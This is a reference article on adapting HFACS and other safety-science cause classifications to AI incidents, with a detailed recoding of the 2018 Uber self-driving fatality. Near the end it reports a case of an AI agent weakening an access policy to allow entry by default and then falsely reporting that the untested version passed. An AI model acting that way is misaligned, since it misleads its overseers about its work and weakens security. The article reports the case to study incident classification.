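# Applying HFACS and other safety-science cause classifications to AI incidents

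## What HFACS is and how it is used to code an accident

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a list of accident causes in four levels. The lowest level holds the unsafe acts of the people closest to the accident, such as a pilot skipping a checklist item. The second holds the preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue, bad weather, or a confusing display. The third covers failures of supervision, and the top level covers the organization's influence. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann built HFACS in the 1990s for US naval aviation. An investigator codes an accident by assigning each cause found to an HFACS category. Once investigators have coded a few hundred accidents, an air force or a regulator can count the causes in each category and see, for instance, whether poor crew coordination turns up more often than it did ten years earlier.

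People have begun to apply HFACS and related classifications to AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Many of these incidents involve learned systems, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. The HFACS categories are hard to apply to such systems because they describe people, who get tired, misread instruments, knowingly break rules and answer to a supervisor. Whether "adverse mental state" or "violation" can sensibly describe a learned system, or only the people around it, depends a good deal on Shappell and Wiegmann's exact definitions.

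### Active failures and latent conditions

The theory behind HFACS comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) looks back on disasters including Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry, and distinguishes two ways in which people help to bring a system down. An active failure is an error or rule-breaking act with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by someone on the front line, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time until a local event triggers it. Latent failures are most likely to come from designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff, who are far from the accident in time and place.

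The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge harbor with its bow doors open. The crew's oversight was the active failure. But the crew was also overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing hard to keep the ship on a tight schedule.

Reason also used figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. It attributed 52 percent of these causes to human performance and 33 percent to design. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the total. That matches the share for failure to follow procedures alone (16 percent of the 52 percent). Lack of knowledge or training accounts for roughly another 9 percent, and an analyst who attributed some of that to operators would get a higher figure. So the split between front-line operators and people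 further from the work depends partly on how the analyst sorts the causes, even in the original evidence for the distinction.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), a later article, uses the term latent "conditions" where the earlier paper used "failures". The newer term fits better because the decisions that create these conditions are not always mistakes. A latent condition is a weakness that was in the system or organization before the accident and helped to cause it. It can make errors more likely at the workplace, for example through time pressure or poor equipment. It can also leave a lasting gap in the defenses, such as an alarm nobody trusts.

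The same article contains Reason's best-known image, the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of defense, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people or written procedures, is like a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. Active failures make some of the holes and latent conditions make others. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for prevention, because nobody can foresee every slip, but an organization can find and fix an unreliable alarm before anyone gets hurt.

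In the 1990 paper, Reason compared latent failures to germs that a body carries without falling ill, but conceded that this metaphor was "far from being a workable theory". Reason wrote that it would fail if people could identify latent failures only in hindsight. This is a worry for anything built on the model, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find some manager's decision that looks bad.

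### The four levels and their categories

Shappell and Wiegmann's more practical complaint was that the theory never specified what the holes are, so accident investigators could not do much with it. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) describes how they drew up a list of concrete failures from more than 300 naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from the Army, the Air Force and the civilian aviation authorities. By 2000 analysts had applied the result to about 1,000 military aviation accidents.

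The number of HFACS categories depends on the edition. The 2000 report has 17. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) has 19 because it adds the physical and the technological environment to the preconditions. The US Defense Department's current version has its own set of 18, and merging the two kinds of violation in the 19-category edition also gives 18. Below, HFACS without a version number means the 19-category edition. Its three organizational categories are the same as in the 2000 report, and their definitions here come from that report.

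| Level | Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error | A lapse of attention, memory or technique in a practiced action |
| | Decision error | A plan that goes ahead as intended but does not suit the situation |
| | Perceptual error | A wrong response to poor or misleading sensory input, such as misjudging height at night |
| | Routine violation | Habitual rule-breaking that those in charge tolerate |
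| | Exceptional violation | An isolated breach, neither typical of the person nor condoned by management |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental state | Mental fatigue, distraction, complacency, overconfidence |
| | Adverse physiological state | Illness, intoxication, lack of oxygen, spatial disorientation |
| | Physical or mental limitation | A task that needs more sight, time, skill or aptitude than the person has |
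| | Crew resource management | Poor communication or coordination within the crew, or with controllers and ground staff |
| | Personal readiness | Turning up unfit for duty, for example after too little rest |
| | Physical environment | Weather, terrain, heat, vibration, lighting |
| | Technological environment | The design of equipment, controls, displays, checklists and automation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Missing training, guidance or oversight |
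| | Planned inappropriate operations | Schedules or crew pairings that put people at unacceptable risk |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | A deficiency that a supervisor knows about and allows to continue |
| | Supervisory violation | A supervisor's willful disregard of rules, such as letting an unlicensed pilot fly |
| Organizational influences | Resource management | Corporate decisions about staff, money and equipment |
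| | Organizational climate | The chain of command, official policies and unofficial culture |
| | Operational process | Procedures, work tempo, incentives and the monitoring of risk |

Several HFACS categories are hard to tell apart by name alone. Errors happen within the rules and violations require willful disregard of them, so a coder has to know what the person intended. Shappell and Wiegmann hold that a coder who finds a routine violation must, by definition, look for the supervisor who tolerated it. If a pilot has the illusion of being higher than the aircraft really is, the coder records the illusion as an adverse physiological state and the pilot's response to it as the perceptual error. If a pilot breaks the rules on rest before a flight, the coder records it under personal readiness rather than as a violation, because the breach happened outside the cockpit and had no immediate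 consequence.

HFACS also covers automation, as part of the technological environment. Shappell and colleagues observe that very reliable automation can make pilots complacent enough to follow it against common sense, while unreliable automation discourages them from using it even where it would help. In both cases, HFACS classifies the automation as part of the operator's surroundings and attributes the unsafe act to the human.

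### Coding a mishap step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) gives the most explicit instructions for coding. According to the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*, the safety centers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard agreed to adopt it after more than a decade with version 7.0. Version 8.0 applies to truck drivers and ship's crews as well as pilots. It keeps the four levels, renames violations "known deviations", and has about a hundred numbered codes for specific failures below the categories.

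In an invented example, a transport plane with two pilots is coming in to land at night. The flying pilot is halfway through the landing checklist when the tower radios a change of runway. The pilot answers, carries on with the approach and never gets back to the next item, lowering the landing gear. The second pilot, who should have checked the gear, is busy looking up the new runway. A warning horn sounds, but a worn switch has been setting it off for weeks, so both pilots take it for another false alarm, and the plane lands on its belly. The squadron's operations officer had received two written complaints about the horn and done nothing. Headquarters had twice put off replacing the switches across the fleet.

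Investigators establish the sequence of events before they assign any codes. For each thing that went wrong (the landing gear stayed up, the crew dismissed the warning horn), they ask why it happened, then why that happened, until they have a map of causes and effects. The Department of Defense insists on this order because arguments over codes distract people from the facts.

They also have to separate human failures from materiel failures, the military's term for equipment failures, and ask whether the surroundings made anything worse. The worn switch is a materiel failure, while the skipped item, the unanswered complaints and the postponed replacements are human failures. Darkness played no part here, so they leave it out. Next the investigators work out how the causes connect. The interruption affected the pilot directly, while headquarters' delay contributed indirectly by leaving the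 bad switch in place. The switch then produced false alarms, which led the crew to discount a true one.

The investigators assign codes only at this stage, using a set of yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the pilot knowingly departed from the rules and answer no, so the act is an error. They then ask whether it was a slip in a practiced task and answer yes, so it is a performance-based error, and they choose the code that fits best. They repeat this process at each higher level.

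| Finding | Code in HFACS 8.0 | Nearest of the 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot skips the landing-gear item | AE102, procedure or checklist not followed correctly | Skill-based error |
| A radio call breaks into the checklist | PC106, distraction/interruption | Adverse mental state |
| False alarms lead the crew to discount the horn | PE202, instrumentation and warning system issues | Technological environment |
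| The second pilot does not check the gear | PP101, ineffective team resource management | Crew resource management |
| The operations officer ignores two complaints | SI006, lack of supervisory responses to critical information | Failure to correct a known problem |
| Headquarters puts off replacing worn switches | OR005, failure to remove worn-out equipment in time | Resource management |

Finally, the investigators write a statement for each code that ties it to the evidence. If they struggle to write one, the code probably does not belong.

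Coders could disagree even about this fairly simple case. Code AE205, "Ignored a Caution/Warning", matches the pilots' response to the horn in name but not in definition. It covers someone who understood a warning and set it aside to deal with what seemed a greater threat, and these pilots did not believe theirs. For the operations officer, SI007 (failing to correct a known hazard) fits about as well as SI006. The Defense Department advises dropping contentious codes and keeping the ones that the evidence and the recommendations for corrective action best support. That is reasonable for an investigator who wants to prevent the next belly landing, but less so for an analyst who later counts codes across hundreds of reports. Researchers have studied separately how often coders agree.

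Some rules in the guide also influence what investigators find. Investigators must code at least one precondition for every unsafe act. If they code the technological environment, they must also look for an organizational failure of resources or policy behind it. These rules make investigators look for causes at higher levels, as Reason would have wanted, but they also mean that a high count of preconditions is partly a result of the instructions.

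For AI, the most important step is probably separating human failures from equipment failures. This is easy for a worn switch, which is clearly equipment. HFACS 8.0 has a code for automation, PE205, which covers automated systems whose design, logic or reliability hurt somebody's performance. But the code can't be applied when a learned system takes a harmful action with no operator in the loop, because there is no person whose performance suffered.

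### How other industries adapt it

HFACS is now used well beyond the Navy. It is still applied mainly to airline accidents, and *An Analysis of Commercial Aircraft Accidents* (2025) uses it to code 57 US accidents from 2020 to 2024. Researchers in other fields tend to modify it first. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 years of work in aviation, rail, shipping and road transport, and finds that researchers redefined categories, regrouped them or added a level for regulation and other outside factors. *Risk Factors Identification of Unsafe Acts in Deep Coal Mine Workers* lists other versions, including one for small and medium-sized chemical companies and one for passenger vessels.

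A well-documented adaptation is SHIELD, the Safety Human Incident and Error Learning Database, which covers aviation and shipping. Stroeve, Kirwan and colleagues (2023), in *Shield Human Factors Taxonomy and Database*, reviewed sixteen existing classifications and built mainly on two of them: NASA's detailed version of HFACS and HERA, a method for analyzing human error in air traffic management. They kept four layers but renamed three, giving Acts, Preconditions, Operational Leadership and Organisation. These layers contain 24 categories and 113 specific factors, more than half of them preconditions.

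The biggest change is in the bottom layer, where Stroeve and colleagues replace HFACS's split between errors and violations with a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A coder asks whether the operator failed to perceive something, planned badly, deviated on purpose, carried out a good plan wrongly or communicated it wrongly. Deliberate deviation is still covered and includes sabotage, whereas the known deviations in HFACS 8.0 apply only if nobody intended the bad outcome. The Organisation layer, at the top, gains a category for economic pressure, including competition and relations with contractors.

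Renaming a level can also move causes from one level to another. SHIELD's Operational Leadership level includes the decisions of a captain in a cockpit or on a ship. HFACS treats a captain as a member of the crew, so it codes a captain's poor coordination as a precondition. Because the same behavior can fall on different levels, comparing the two systems' totals level by level would be a mistake. Stroeve and colleagues report good questionnaire scores for SHIELD from aviation and maritime users, which is evidence that people like using it but not that two people would code an accident alike.

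### Why AI researchers look to aviation

*Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, attributes much of the safety of air travel to the aviation industry's practice of archiving accidents and incidents in a shared database and analyzing them systematically, considering both technology and people. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI systems, follows this model.

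Aviation and AI safety use the word "incident" differently. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an incident, unless it burns someone, which makes it an accident. An AI incident, as defined earlier, involves harm, so it corresponds to an aviation accident. Near misses need to be collected separately. The Department of Defense wants investigators to analyze them as rigorously as serious mishaps because the same latent failures often appear in both.

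A larger difference is in the information available for coding. Aviation investigators have flight data and expert inquiries, and aircraft do broadly similar things from one flight to the next. AI systems are used in hiring, medicine, driving and chat, and the reports about them come from whoever chooses to submit one.

As of December 2026, no AI incident database appears to use a version of HFACS made for AI. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* instead describes a classification from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University. Two annotators independently record the harms, the organizations and technologies involved, and the circumstances. A tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify the database's reports, and the tracker's developers say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

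*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) is closer to HFACS in its concerns. It argues that earlier classifications often record the type of incident but neglect contributing factors, and its own scheme adds causes and responsible entities. The scheme still has no equivalent of Reason's levels, which link an act to supervision and then to the organization. Anyone who wants to trace an AI incident through those levels has to try applying the aviation categories to it.

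## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle death coded with HFACS

The clearest published attempt to apply HFACS to an AI accident concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an experimental Uber car driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone. The evidence is far better than for most AI incidents. The car logged what its software computed, a camera filmed the operator, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, published its final report 20 months later.

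### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) provides the timings used here. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was going about 44 mph on a test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its automated driving system located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its recent movements and from what objects of that class usually do.

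Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's movement history. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman killed in Tempe as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
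|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her; the system changes the class to "other" and predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | The class changes to vehicle, again standing still |
| 3.9 | Still a vehicle, now with a predicted path along the next lane |
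| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class alternates several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | The class changes to bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Still a bicycle, with a predicted path along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and holds back braking |
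| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

Uber deliberately built in the delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact because it worried that false alarms would send the car into violent maneuvers. It defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, unless the operator took over sooner. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

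After that second, the system would brake up to its limit only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic brakes avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are a best case. But when a British research center re-created the crash on a closed course, a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower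 speed.

### The operator, the company and the state

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. According to a video service's records, her account streamed a television show for the entire trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough and her view was clear. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time.

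Uber banned phones at the wheel and had cameras pointing at its operators. Managers rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and they fired nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the fatal crash.

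About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, so it knew about a hazard that its software made little allowance for.

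Arizona did not ask companies for an application or safety plan if they tested with a person in the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate the ones it received.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to pay less attention when automation is reliable) as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

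### The published HFACS table

Stanton (2019) coded the crash for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research organization, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. The table below summarizes the coding, with the level names used earlier.

| Level | Category | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational influences | Organizational process | Uber did not identify risky behavior in the testing program |
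| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | The operator had too many tasks |
| | Failure to correct a problem | Uber's test plans did not identify risky behavior by drivers |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment | A paved area looked like a crossing, and the signs against crossing had no lighting |
| | Technological environment | Uber disabled Volvo's safety system; the software misclassified the obstacle |
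| | Adverse physiological state | The pedestrian was intoxicated |
| | Physical or mental limitation | The operator's tasks conflicted |
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | The pedestrian did not use the crossing |
| | Perceptual error | The operator lost awareness of the road |
| | Routine violation | The operator allegedly watched a television show |

The only unsafe acts listed are those of the pedestrian and the operator, although the software was steering, accelerating and monitoring the road. Stanton codes "misclassification of obstacle" under the technological environment, which makes it a precondition, on the same level as an unlit sign. Automation normally goes there in HFACS, but the result is odd here because the operator was not driving during those 19 minutes.

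Several other entries don't quite match the definitions. Stanton's "failure to correct a problem" is a failure to notice one. Phone use is coded as a routine violation, which requires that managers tolerated it, but nothing in the table shows that they did. The table also codes the pedestrian's acts next to the operator's, although the pedestrian had no supervisor or employer whose failures an analyst could look for at the higher levels.

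Stanton published in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, and relied on a short preliminary report and news coverage. Stanton warned that details might change, and some did. The analysis describes the road as unlit, but the NTSB found that working streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough. It also says that Uber's software determined that emergency braking was needed, but the car didn't brake because Uber had disabled Volvo's brakes. Uber's system had its own braking function, but was designed to withhold it. The operator's conflicting tasks also look less important now, because data from the tablet show that she wasn't using the device.

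### A recoding with the final findings

The next table is this reference's own recoding of the NTSB's final findings, using the 19-category edition of HFACS. Of the 19 findings, only ten describe something that went wrong before the crash. In the other nine, the NTSB rules out factors, assesses later repairs, advises regulators or makes general points. One of the ten combines a software failure with a management failure, so it takes up two rows.

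| NTSB finding | HFACS category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Uber rarely checked the video of its operators | Inadequate supervision | One |
| Uber did not recognize and counter the risk of complacency | Operational process | One |
| Uber did not manage the risks from its software's limitations | Operational process | One |
| Uber had an inadequate safety culture | Organizational climate | One |
| Uber removed the second operator | Planned inappropriate operations or resource management | Two |
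| Uber switched off Volvo's warning and brakes without fully replacing them | Technological environment or resource management | Two |
| The operator looked away for long periods, an effect of complacency | Adverse mental state, with a violation or a skill-based error | Several |
| The pedestrian crossed in front of the car, possibly because of drugs | Adverse physiological state, with a decision error, a perceptual error or a violation | Several |
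| The system misclassified the pedestrian and mispredicted her path | No category | None |
| The system did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable | No category | None |
| Arizona had no safety review for test vehicles | No category | None |

HFACS works best for classifying the findings about Uber's management. Four findings each fit naturally into one category, and all four concern supervision or the organization. Another analyst could still classify some of them differently, for instance by counting the lack of measures against complacency as inadequate supervision.

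Removing the second operator fits two categories because it was both a crewing plan and a corporate decision about staff. Switching off Volvo's system belongs under the technological environment because the operator lost a collision warning that might have made her look up. Volvo's simulation put that warning 2.5 seconds before impact. The company's decision to go without the equipment belongs at the organizational level.

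The operator's behavior is harder to code. She broke a rule on purpose, so "violation" seems right, but she fits neither the routine nor the exceptional kind well. Routine violations are habits that management tolerates, and Uber fired or retrained the operators it caught, which suggests it did not tolerate this one, although it hardly checked. Her conduct was not isolated enough to be exceptional, since 18 other operators had done the same. A coder could instead classify her failure to notice the pedestrian as an attention lapse, which is a skill-based error, with complacency as the precondition. The NTSB supports both readings, since it calls her behavior deliberate and also a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency alone doesn't explain everything, because the show was streaming before the car reached a public road, but she may have become complacent on earlier trips, as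 she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB could not determine whether the pedestrian failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, so it is unclear whether she made a perceptual error or a decision error. Her crossing broke Arizona law, but it would count as an HFACS violation only if it was willful.

Arizona's missing review fits nowhere because the four levels stop at the organization, without the level for regulators that some adaptations add.

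The two software failures are a more basic problem. Stanton's choice, the technological environment, is the nearest category, but it is a precondition, and a precondition is supposed to help explain somebody's unsafe act. The misclassification doesn't explain why the operator looked down, because she had no alert about it until 0.2 seconds before impact, and she had already looked up by then. If the software influenced her at all, it was probably by working well on earlier trips. HFACS can record reliability that makes an operator complacent, but it has no proper category for the software's failure during those five seconds.

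Coding the misclassification as a precondition is still defensible. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and asked whether Uber had put enough layers of protection around it. On this view, a classification error is a foreseeable hazard, like fog, and the failures worth coding are the missing protections. This works fairly well for a test car with a person on board, but it would not work for a car with nobody inside, where there may be no operator's act for the precondition to explain.

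Even in the Tempe case, leaving the software out of the unsafe acts can hide a useful fix. Someone who counted only unsafe acts across many similar crashes would mostly see distracted operators and careless pedestrians. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's movement history when the classification changed, to allow for jaywalking and to brake without the one-second delay. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Uber was testing its own product, but the result suggests that changing the software could have prevented the death even with an inattentive operator.

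An analyst could also treat the software as the driver and the operator as its supervisor, which would move her inattention up two levels.

### HFACS against seven other methods

Stanton's table was part of a larger comparison. The RAC Foundation was preparing a trial of in-depth road crash investigation and wanted to know which method to use, so Stanton analyzed the Tempe crash with eight:

- **HFACS.**
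- **AcciMap**, a diagram of decisions and events from equipment up to government.
- **STAMP–CAST**, which looks for failures of control.
- **Fault tree analysis**, which works backward from the accident through combinations of causes.
- **Bow-Tie**, which puts causes on one side of a hazardous event and consequences on the other.
- **STEP**, a timeline with a row for each person or object.
- **FRAM**, which examines how ordinary variations in performance combine.
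- **EAST**, which looks for failures in networks of tasks, people and information.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues describe four sets of criteria in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, a research paper on the same comparison. They first asked whether a method covers six levels, from equipment to government, and only AcciMap and STAMP–CAST covered all six.

They then checked each method against seven principles of accident causation from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Two of these are that accidents involve many people beyond the road users, and that performance drifts from safe to unsafe under economic and other pressures. AcciMap met six of the seven principles, more than any other method, but did not meet the one about drift.

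The third set concerned the quality of the method, including the evidence for its reliability and validity. AcciMap and fault tree analysis rated highest on this set. AcciMap also rated highest on the fourth set, which covered practical matters such as training and ease of use. The next table gives some of the ratings from the last two sets.

| Criterion | AcciMap | HFACS | Fault tree analysis | STAMP–CAST |
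|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Applicability to road crashes | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Traceability of influences | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Built-in categories | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ease of use | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Time needed | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |

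These ratings are the researchers' own judgment. Stanton's report lists three raters, Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, who all co-wrote the paper, and gives no measure of how closely they agreed. Two of the four sets of criteria, the six levels and the seven principles, favor AcciMap from the start because Rasmussen created them as well as AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge this about the principles. Stanton co-developed EAST but did not pick it, which counts in their favor.

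AcciMap's lead over HFACS is modest on the criteria that don't come from Rasmussen, and both methods got the same ratings for reliability, validity and ease of use. The two analyses of the Tempe crash differ more clearly in what they include. Stanton's AcciMap shows Uber's dispute with California over test permits, the Arizona governor's encouragement to test there, the race to release a driverless car and the lack of international standards, none of which appears in the HFACS table.

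AcciMap's main weakness is that it has no built-in categories, so results from many crashes are hard to combine. Stanton's first recommendation was to develop such categories. The case against HFACS is therefore weaker than the overall result suggests, at least for anyone who wants to compare hundreds of incidents rather than understand one.

### A 2026 study of automated-driving crashes

One crash can't show how common its causes are. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Safety Failures in Autonomous Driving*, Rahardjo, Winnyarto and colleagues (2026) look at many more reports and conclude that failures in automated driving are "predominantly socio-technical", meaning that they come from a combination of people, organizations and technology. This would be a good argument for using methods like HFACS on AI if the evidence supported it.

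The study combines Reason's Swiss cheese model with SHELL instead of using HFACS. SHELL examines how a person interacts with software (which includes rules and procedures), hardware, the environment and other people. The cases come from crash reports that manufacturers and operators must submit to NHTSA, covering October 2024 to October 2025. The crashes involved both highly automated cars and cars with driver assistance that a human has to supervise.

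Rahardjo and colleagues describe first assigning each failure to one of five layers of defense: governance and policy, perception, planning and decision-making, control and actuation, and the human–machine interface. They then classified it by the kind of interaction that broke down. But they don't report how many cases they coded, how often each kind of failure occurred or whether two coders agreed. Without those numbers, "predominantly" is unsupported. Their tables of failure types cite earlier research rather than particular crashes.

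The study's monthly crash counts rose over the period. Rahardjo and colleagues take the rise as a sign that automation has not reduced crashes enough. The study doesn't adjust the counts for how many automated cars were on the road or how far they drove, so they can't show whether driving became more or less safe.

The method also biases the result toward human involvement. Every SHELL interaction has a person on one side, so a coder has to describe even a technical fault as a problem between a person and something else. Rahardjo and colleagues coded a miscalibrated sensor as a failure between people and hardware, and bad weather that hides a pedestrian from the sensors as a failure between people and the environment. They also left out purely mechanical failures unrelated to automation. Their conclusion may well be right, and the Tempe crash is consistent with it, but their method cannot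 test whether people were involved because it requires a person in every failure.

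## Unsafe acts: whether an AI system can commit an error or a violation

HFACS has no suitable category for the misclassification in Tempe because its lowest level covers only people's acts. An analyst can treat a learned system's wrong output as an equipment failure, as part of the user's environment, or as an unsafe act in its own right. The choice matters mostly because it determines which causes the analyst looks for next.

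### One missed tumor, placed three ways

In an invented case, a hospital uses software that scores mammograms from 0 to 100 for signs of cancer. The manufacturer states on the label that the software detects 90 percent of cancers. A radiologist hesitates over a small shadow on one scan, sees a score of 4 and clears the patient. Eleven months later, another doctor finds a tumor in the same spot. The hospital had recently bought a new scanner, and the software's training data contained almost no images from that type of machine.

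Suppose the hospital treats the low score as an equipment failure. The *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* from UTMB, a medical university in Texas, defines a device failure or malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including claims on the label, or otherwise perform as intended. One missed tumor doesn't prove a malfunction, because a labeled detection rate of 90 percent allows for one miss in ten. The hospital would have to measure the detection rate on the new scanner. If it is 70 percent, the system has malfunctioned and the manufacturer has something to fix. If it is still 90 percent, the coder has no malfunction to record, even though the patient got a wrong diagnosis.

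A road-vehicle standard from ISO (2022) covers hazards from failures and from this second situation, which it calls "performance insufficiencies." TNO (2025), a Dutch research organization, says the standard is meant to ensure that a system is safe even when it works as designed.

In medicine, AI incidents are usually labeled as equipment problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about devices that use machine learning. The reporting system has three event types (malfunction, injury and death), and 91 percent of the reports are filed under malfunction. In a significant share of reports, the written description doesn't seem to match the category.

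The second option is to treat the score as part of the radiologist's environment. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the US regulation on such software, describes it as "intended to aid" in characterizing lesions, which leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Clearing the patient is then the unsafe act, probably a decision error, and the misleading score is a precondition. This option applies only if the score influenced the radiologist. If the hospital let the software clear low-scoring scans by itself, there would be no human act for the score to influence.

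The third option puts the misclassification on the lowest level, next to the radiologist's decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats an AI agent's "cognitive errors" as the factor closest to an incident.

| Placement of the low score | What the coder looks for next | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | Whether the software met its specifications | A repair, a recall or a corrected label |
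| Radiologist's environment | Why the radiologist trusted the score | Have radiologists record their own reading before they see the score |
| Act in its own right | Why the software scored this scan wrongly | Retrain it on images from the new scanner, and test it before use |

The third placement seems best for counting causes across many incidents, because it records the wrong output whether or not a person was involved and whether or not the product met its specifications. It doesn't require anyone to believe that software has a mind. It is also compatible with the second placement, since the same score can be both the software's error and a precondition for the radiologist's. The U.S. Department of Defense already does something similar with people, coding a supervisor who also commits an active failure as a separate "mishap person". A hospital might blame the software and stop there,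 so a coder would still have to look for the preconditions behind the software's error.

There is also a case for classifying the interaction between people and the AI system. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents by what broke down between people and an AI agent, a system that acts toward a user's goals. They argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does before a person is involved again. In the mammogram case, a radiologist who reads every scan can overrule a bad score, but patients lose that protection when the software clears scans alone.

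### Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors

If a wrong output can count as an act, the next question is whether HFACS's three types of error describe it. These types were written for pilots, and each one both describes what went wrong and gives a psychological explanation for it.

Some AI agent failures look much like skill-based errors, the lapses people make in practiced actions. *AgentDoG2* (2026), which includes a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory scheme for labeling agents' failures, describes an agent that creates a temporary link to share a file, finishes its main task and never revokes the link. This resembles a pilot forgetting to lower the landing gear. But the usual remedies for a pilot, such as a checklist or fewer interruptions, are meant for someone who knows the task and had a momentary lapse, whereas an agent might omit the step every time.

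Shappell and Wiegmann also include poor technique in this category. They note that two pilots with identical training can handle an aircraft very differently, partly because of ability and personality. Copies of one AI model share learned parameters, so a flaw in "technique" is likely to appear in all of them. Such a flaw is more like a design defect in a fleet of aircraft than one pilot's bad habit.

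Decision errors fit better. Shappell and Wiegmann's examples include applying the wrong procedure after misdiagnosing an emergency, which an investigator can often recognize by comparing the plan with the situation. In another AgentDoG2 case, an agent writes an access policy that denies entry by default and passes every test. It then receives a baseless complaint that the rules are in the wrong order. Instead of repeating the tests, the agent rewrites the policy to allow entry by default and reports that the new version passed.

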